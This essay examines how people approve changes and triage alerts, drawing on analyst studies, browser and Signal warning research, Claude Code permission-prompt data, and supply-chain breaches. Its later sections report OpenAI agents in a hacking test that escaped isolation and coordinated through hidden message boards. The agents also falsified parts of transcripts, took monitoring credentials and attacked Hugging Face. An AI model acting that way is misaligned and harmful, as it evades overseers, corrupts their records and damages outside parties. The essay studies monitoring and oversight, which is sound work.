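Analysts often could not explain an alert because they did not know that something had changed. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking staff at the next desks could not explain either. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts. In another case, heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company made sense once an analyst discovered that the customer had just bought that company. Of the 20 people surveyed, 15 agreed that keeping up with configuration changes was difficult but necessary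 for diagnosing an alert, and one disagreed.

A change record would have shortened both investigations. Asking the system's owner is the next best option, but the owner may not know about the change. Some customers learned of changes to their own systems only when the analysts asked about them.

Being answerable for a decision doesn't always make it more accurate. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some centres judged analysts by how many cases they closed, which rewards quick answers. In their own interviews, analysts who monitored other companies' networks said they forwarded many doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing a real one. The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts at only seven centres, so the study can't show how common either pressure is.

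Some analysts have little room to use what they know. Kersten (2023) describes centres where the first analyst to see an alarm follows a fixed procedure for that type of alarm. The analyst brings in outside knowledge only if the procedure includes a step like calling the system's owner.

Analysts who know their environment can still judge alarms fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from that centre, and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem and why. They were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. They could also have missed many attacks, because if 83 of 100 alarms were harmless, someone who dismissed all of them would score just as well. The poor justifications are a particular problem for approval, because an investigator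 may later have little evidence besides the reason the approver wrote down.

### When something familiar changes

Browsers check a website's certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site. If the check fails, someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it warns the user and lets them decide whether to continue.

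For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, most about certificates or malicious software. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which warnings came from attacks, and continuing to a site with an expired certificate may be sensible, so these percentages are not error rates.

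The gap between the browsers also overstates the difference in their users' caution. Firefox could remember an exception, so someone who visited the same faulty site nine times might count once in Firefox but nine times in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users open some important sites with faulty certificates, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

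Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer produces the same warning on every visit. If they are right, people notice when something familiar changes, though they still continue past more than half of the warnings.

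People also responded fastest to the warning they saw most often, which was for an unrecognised issuer. About half of the users who continued past it did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. This is consistent with *habituation*, a weakening response to a repeated signal.

Some users were more careful than Firefox's default, which made exceptions permanent. In 21.3% of cases where users opened the dialog for adding an exception, they unticked that option, in effect choosing a temporary exception over re-baselining.

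Experiments with messaging apps are smaller, but the researchers stage the attack, so they know the right answer. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, identifies each user by a key. A contact's key changes if the contact reinstalls the app, and also appears to change if someone intercepts the conversation. Two users can tell which has happened by comparing keys in person or over the phone.

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues had 28 computer science students exchange messages with "Bob", a researcher in another room, and then simulated an interception. The researchers instructed the students to verify Bob's identity and mentioned that they could call him into the room. All 28 noticed a problem, because their messages no longer went through, and 24 read the app's explanation that Bob's key had changed, but only seven compared the keys correctly.

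Another 13 wrongly believed that they had verified Bob. Six of them thought that accepting the new key verified him. Four met him or asked him questions, which might confirm his identity but not that the key was his. An approver could make the same mistake with the invoice agent. The finance manager may truthfully confirm having asked for a new feature, but this does not show that the code now running is that feature.

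For the seven students who did the correct check, the app reported that the keys did not match but gave no advice on what to do next. One participant responded, "Well great, and now what?" Only three of the seven suspected an attack.

The sample was small, and the students had more help than most users would get. In a pilot without the explanation and the hint about Bob, none of six colleagues managed to compare keys. Even after instruction, people took about 11 minutes to find and complete the check, according to research cited in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Vaziripour and colleagues responded by simplifying the check in Signal and adding prompts for it.

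Similar warnings appear in SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, when a server's key changes. Indiana University's *Why is SSH Secure Shell for Windows warning me* tells users to confirm the change with someone they trust, such as the server's administrator, before accepting the new key. For *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, Gutmann (2011) asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how many users had called or emailed to confirm a key in the past several years. The staff could not remember or find a record of a single case. Gutmann had planned an experiment on how carefully users compare keys, but dropped it because the rate of checking was already as low as it could be.

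This is weaker evidence than the Signal experiment, since it depends on what staff remembered and some users may have asked a colleague instead. Other evidence is scarce. *A Large-Scale Analysis of SSHFP records* (2022) notes that little research exists even on how people verify a server's key the first time they connect.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

The largest recent study of approvers comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

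To test how carefully people review permission prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's *auto mode*, in which a language model reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

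The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Anthropic was testing a product that it was about to make the default, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake had no consequences for them. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through browser warnings. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because it was equally artificial at the start.

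The study tested only vigilance. The danger was visible in the commands themselves, and the testers had no change record to look up and no owner to call. The study therefore provides little evidence about the knowledge needed to tell the invoice agent's two Mondays apart.

Auto mode's own errors suggest why that knowledge still matters. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic does not regard auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

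Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have differed from other users in their work or experience.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% among the most experienced. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing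 a default they never liked.

Other users keep the prompts but create rules that let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule. Many of these rules allow practically anything, because they cover any program the agent writes in a language such as Python. They resemble suppression rules with no end date that people create when they are tired of an alarm.

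Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026) that people who review the actions of fast-moving agents only rubber-stamp them. He blames *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment, and proposes that people oversee the rules agents work under instead of individual transactions.

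Tidwell offers no data, but Anthropic's experiment supports his claim that people rubber-stamp approvals. The experiment does not show that automation bias is the cause, since habituation or indifference to a test environment could produce the same approvals. His alternative is also similar to re-baselining. Someone who approves a new baseline decides what the agent may do from then on without triggering an alarm, and might do this a few times a week instead of dozens of times a day.

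### What a phone call is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the approver's accuracy depends on having something to check. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is malicious, and that an approver who only reads the requests approves 99% of the legitimate ones and 80% of the malicious ones. Suppose also that calling the change's owner cuts the 80% to 10%. For comparison, the table includes an approver who approves 95% of malicious requests, as the testers did after 50 prompts.

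| Approver, for 10,000 requests | Malicious changes approved | Legitimate changes approved | Share of approved changes that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Tired, passes 95% of malicious requests | 95 | 9,801 | 0.96% |
| Reads each request | 80 | 9,801 | 0.8% |
| Also calls the owner | 10 | 9,801 | 0.1% |

The general rule is

odds after approval = odds before × (b / g)

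where b is the share of malicious requests that the approver passes and g is the share of legitimate ones. For the approver who only reads, b/g is 0.81, so an approved change is almost as likely to be malicious as one that nobody reviewed. The call reduces b/g to 0.10.

As with a detector, the review doesn't change the odds if an attack and a legitimate change look identical to the approver, because b then equals g. Being stricter about every change doesn't help, because it lowers b and g together.

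At five minutes each, 10,000 calls take about 830 hours and stop 70 more malicious changes, or one for every 12 hours of calling. If only one change in about 2,080 is malicious, as in the earlier example of a company with 40 legitimate changes a week, stopping one takes about 250 hours. That much time might be worth spending to protect suppliers' bank details, but not to check a new spelling rule in the agent's prompt.

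### Conditions for useful approval

Approvers need to receive few enough requests that they can think about each one. The Anthropic testers' decline and the quick clicks on common browser warnings both support this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This contrast is at best weak evidence, because people may reject a plan for reasons of taste rather than safety.

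Monitors routinely produce far more alerts than people could review one by one. Limin Yang (2024) reports that one at an American supercomputing centre produced 115 million between 2018 and 2022. Software has to filter most of them, and auto mode is one way to divide the work between software and people. It returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people mainly see sessions in which actions are repeatedly blocked.

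The approver also needs a source that the requester does not control, such as the finance team's change record or a phone call to the supplier. That source must provide evidence about the right fact, which the Signal users' conversations with Bob did not.

An approval request should state in plain words what has changed. Chrome named the certificate fault in the main text of its warning, and the share of users who continued varied by 24 percentage points between faults. Firefox named the fault in a second dialog, and the share varied much less. Few users open details behind a link; they clicked on Chrome's "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of cases. A line such as "this agent can now edit suppliers' bank details" would tell an approver more than a list of altered settings or a deviation score. Analysts in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues distrusted alarms that gave no reason.

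Requiring more clicks does not make up for an unclear explanation. Chrome users continued past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that extra steps then only delay them.

The approver should be someone other than the requester. None of these studies compares separate approval with self-approval, so the argument rests mainly on incentives. People who want to finish a task have a reason to approve whatever is blocking it, and Schröder and colleagues saw four students accept the new key without reading the text, apparently so they could resume messaging. Requiring a second person also prevents an attacker who takes over the requester's account from approving the change with that account. But the second person needs to know enough about the work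 to judge the change, or the approval becomes a formality.

An approval should apply to one version of the change. Each exception that Firefox remembered covered one certificate on one website, so a different faulty certificate would bring the warning back. A standing permission for any Python program has no such limit. Anthropic found that its reviewing model sometimes treated approval of a similar earlier action as consent to a new one, and a hurried person could easily do the same.

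This condition makes it harder to keep requests few. If approval lapses with every edit, the approver will receive many trivial requests and soon stop reading them. A company could record approval of each exact version but ask a person to review the agent only when it can do something that the last version a person examined could not.

### Deterrence and the trail

An approval process can be useful even if the approver rarely catches anything, because employees who have to submit a malicious change to a named colleague may decide not to try. None of these studies measures this deterrent effect. It is probably weaker for an outside attacker who never expects to face anyone at the company.

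The stronger reply to sceptics is that approval creates a record. If a supplier reports a missing payment in November, the company can look up who requested the change to the invoice agent, who approved it and which version they approved. Investigators can then find other changes approved on the same grounds and restore a baseline from before the first of them. This works even if the approver was careless, as long as the record is accurate and an attacker can't alter it.

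A careless approval can also do harm by giving a malicious change a record that seems to explain later alarms. An approval that took two seconds looks the same to an investigator as one that followed a phone call, unless the record includes what the approver checked.

The entry for the invoice agent might therefore record which finance manager confirmed the feature, the time of the call and the version they discussed. These facts are more useful than an explanation of why the change seemed reasonable, because the analysts Moosmann and colleagues studied were usually right about an alarm but could rarely justify their decision correctly. Anyone can also ask the finance manager later whether the call took place.

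## Incidents in which malicious and legitimate change were confused

In 2020, staff at FireEye, an American security company, noticed that an employee had two phones registered for confirming logins. They called the employee, who had registered only one. The other belonged to intruders who had entered FireEye's network through Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. The call about this small change helped expose one of the largest known attacks through a software update.

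### Malicious code in software updates

Intruders hid malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software before the company signed and released it. From March 2020, customers received the code in genuine SolarWinds updates, which their administrators had good reason to approve. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. A customer's change record for the update would have covered the malicious code too. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then disguised its traffic as Orion's own, so there was little to detect by comparing network traffic with a baseline. FireEye published its findings in December 2020, about nine months after the first affected updates.

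In the XZ Utils case, the attacker was also the approver, so asking the owner of the change to confirm it would have meant asking the attacker. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a maintainer, with authority to release new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let whoever controlled it run commands on some servers through SSH. Linux developers noticed that a memory-checking tool reported errors in the new version, and they worked with Jia Tan to fix them. The next release worked around the errors and kept the backdoor.

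Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing database software. Logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the backdoored release and before most widely used versions of Linux had adopted it. A monitor of login times might have flagged the same delay, but someone would still have had to decide that half a second was worth investigating and then read the code to find the cause.

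The third case involved postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark, though Postmark had not published the package. According to Koi Security, it worked as promised for 15 versions. The next version added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Users installed the change themselves when they updated the package, and Koi reported it about a week later, in September 2025.

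A baseline of the agents' tool calls would have missed the extra recipient, because each agent still called the same tool with the same message and the package added the recipient afterwards. A monitor on the outgoing mail would have shown a new address on every email.

### An authorised model with unauthorised behaviour

Outsiders planted the malicious code in all three packages. With AI agents, an authorised change can also introduce unwanted behaviour that nobody planted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

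Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

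A baseline learned from earlier models would probably have flagged this model constantly, because OpenAI had built it for long sessions and repeated attempts. Learning a new baseline from its first weeks of use would have removed those alarms, but that baseline might also have included the model's attempts to get round restrictions.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. The company noticed it during monitored use and paused access. It then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions. In its post, the company does not say who first noticed the behaviour, how they interpreted it or how long the pause lasted.

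The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm seems false. This is convenient, but it gives up the protection of a separate approver.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated every action they missed as low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the action. OpenAI has since restored limited access and adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often, but it gives no false-alarm rate from before or after the adjustment.

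### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that post on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability.

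OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, traces the change in behaviour to May. During training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, until the store worked as a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw at this stage, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials to install packages from the store. The invoice agent on the second Monday similarly had an old permission that it had never used in this way.

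A baseline of the agents' use of the store could have flagged the first notes as new, but an adaptive baseline might not have flagged later ones. The first note dates from 12 May, so when the agents started a replacement board on 8 July, 57 of the previous 90 days came after that note.

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools did notice several deviations, three of them before the breach:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | First response |
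|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Staff found an intrusion, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
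| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Staff investigated and stopped the test |

The alert of 27 June is the closest match to the invoice agent's problem. The tool worked, and the responders found the right source and discovered that the agents were using the package store as a message board. But they seem to have misjudged whether this behaviour was acceptable.

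OpenAI does not give their reasons. A plausible explanation is that the alarm looked harmless because ExploitGym was an approved hacking test, in which agents should be looking for weaknesses. But the approval covered only attacks on the test's targets, not on the network around them. An approver who checks only whether a planned activity exists can miss this difference.

When the store failed eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board the responders had discovered, or understand its importance. OpenAI fixed the flaw that the agents had exploited and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

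Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This was malicious drift without an outside attacker, since the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody had authorised.

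### A change that training reinforced

Some of the drift began during training. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning its models had written in training and found that the models increasingly probed their surroundings when a tool was missing or broken. Some received a reward for finishing a task this way, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. The training was an authorised change to the model, but OpenAI had not intended this result.

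The same review describes a training run in which the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while its more serious forms, such as sharing data with agents that should not have had it, rose sharply. A simple baseline of message counts could have missed this rise, but a monitor that examined the messages' content might have detected it.

In July 2026, the agents also attempted a supply-chain attack, similar to the three software cases. Starting on 9 July, they placed their own software image in the package store under a trusted image's name. A system that requested the trusted image could have received the substitute, and a log of names and requests would have looked normal. Comparing the image's hash with that of the approved version could have exposed the swap. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems had fetched the substitute.

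### How the two companies found the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. It uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the compromise. The attack began on Saturday 11 July, and by Monday the company had locked the agents out. Hugging Face may have had an easier judgment to make than OpenAI's on-call staff, because it had no approved test that could explain an intruder collecting its passwords. The activity was also far more severe by then, so we can tell little from the comparison about which company had the better monitor.

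Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data had been affected. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. The alert of 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files that contained Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

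That was nine days after the breach began and 55 days after an OpenAI team first saw the message board. The decisive evidence came from asking someone outside the monitored system, as it did when FireEye asked an employee about a second phone. OpenAI had been investigating its own alert for a day without any sign that the two incidents were connected.

OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads its models' reasoning in training and tests, and says this monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But the June alert had already reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. A new rule for responding to alerts may prove more useful. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, although this means interrupting harmless work more often. The rule would have changed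 the June decision only if the responders had not accepted an approved hacking test as a conclusive explanation.

### An investigation blocked as an attack

The opposite error occurred during Hugging Face's response to the breach. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to commercial AI models, but it contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face explained that these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

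The filters judged the content of the requests rather than comparing them with a learned baseline, so this was not the kind of false alarm the invoice agent might cause. In both cases, though, it is hard to tell legitimate activity from an attack, and to do so a provider would need some outside record of who its customers' responders are.

Hugging Face had to change tools during an emergency. It moved the work to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It does not report how much time it lost before the switch. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems. A smaller company without the hardware or staff to run such a model might have lost much more. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says that its experience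 is not an argument against safety filters.

### What case reports leave out

These cases became public because something went wrong. OpenAI disclosed the May observation and the June alert only in its account of the breach they preceded. If the agents had stopped in June, OpenAI might never have disclosed the alert. Companies have little reason to publish attacks that a monitor stopped early, and even less to publish false alarms. A collection of incidents like this one therefore can't show how often approvers judge correctly.

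The June decision is also hard to assess fairly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on warnings, and the company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts came from harmless tests. Letting one more test continue would look like an ordinary mistake if there had been hundreds of these alerts, but careless if this was the first.

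The account of who noticed what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal starting date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where they noted it. They add that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their wording and emphasis.

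The records of these incidents also need to be read with care. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them. The changes were always small and made it appear that the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Axios reports that the agents also gained access to 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

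Published accounts also disagree on when OpenAI and Hugging Face were first in contact. OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. A Reuters story that appeared in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* reported that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The sources also differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

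METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anyone designing an approval process would also benefit from knowing how many similar alarms the same staff had closed in the preceding months, and how many of those had been harmless.
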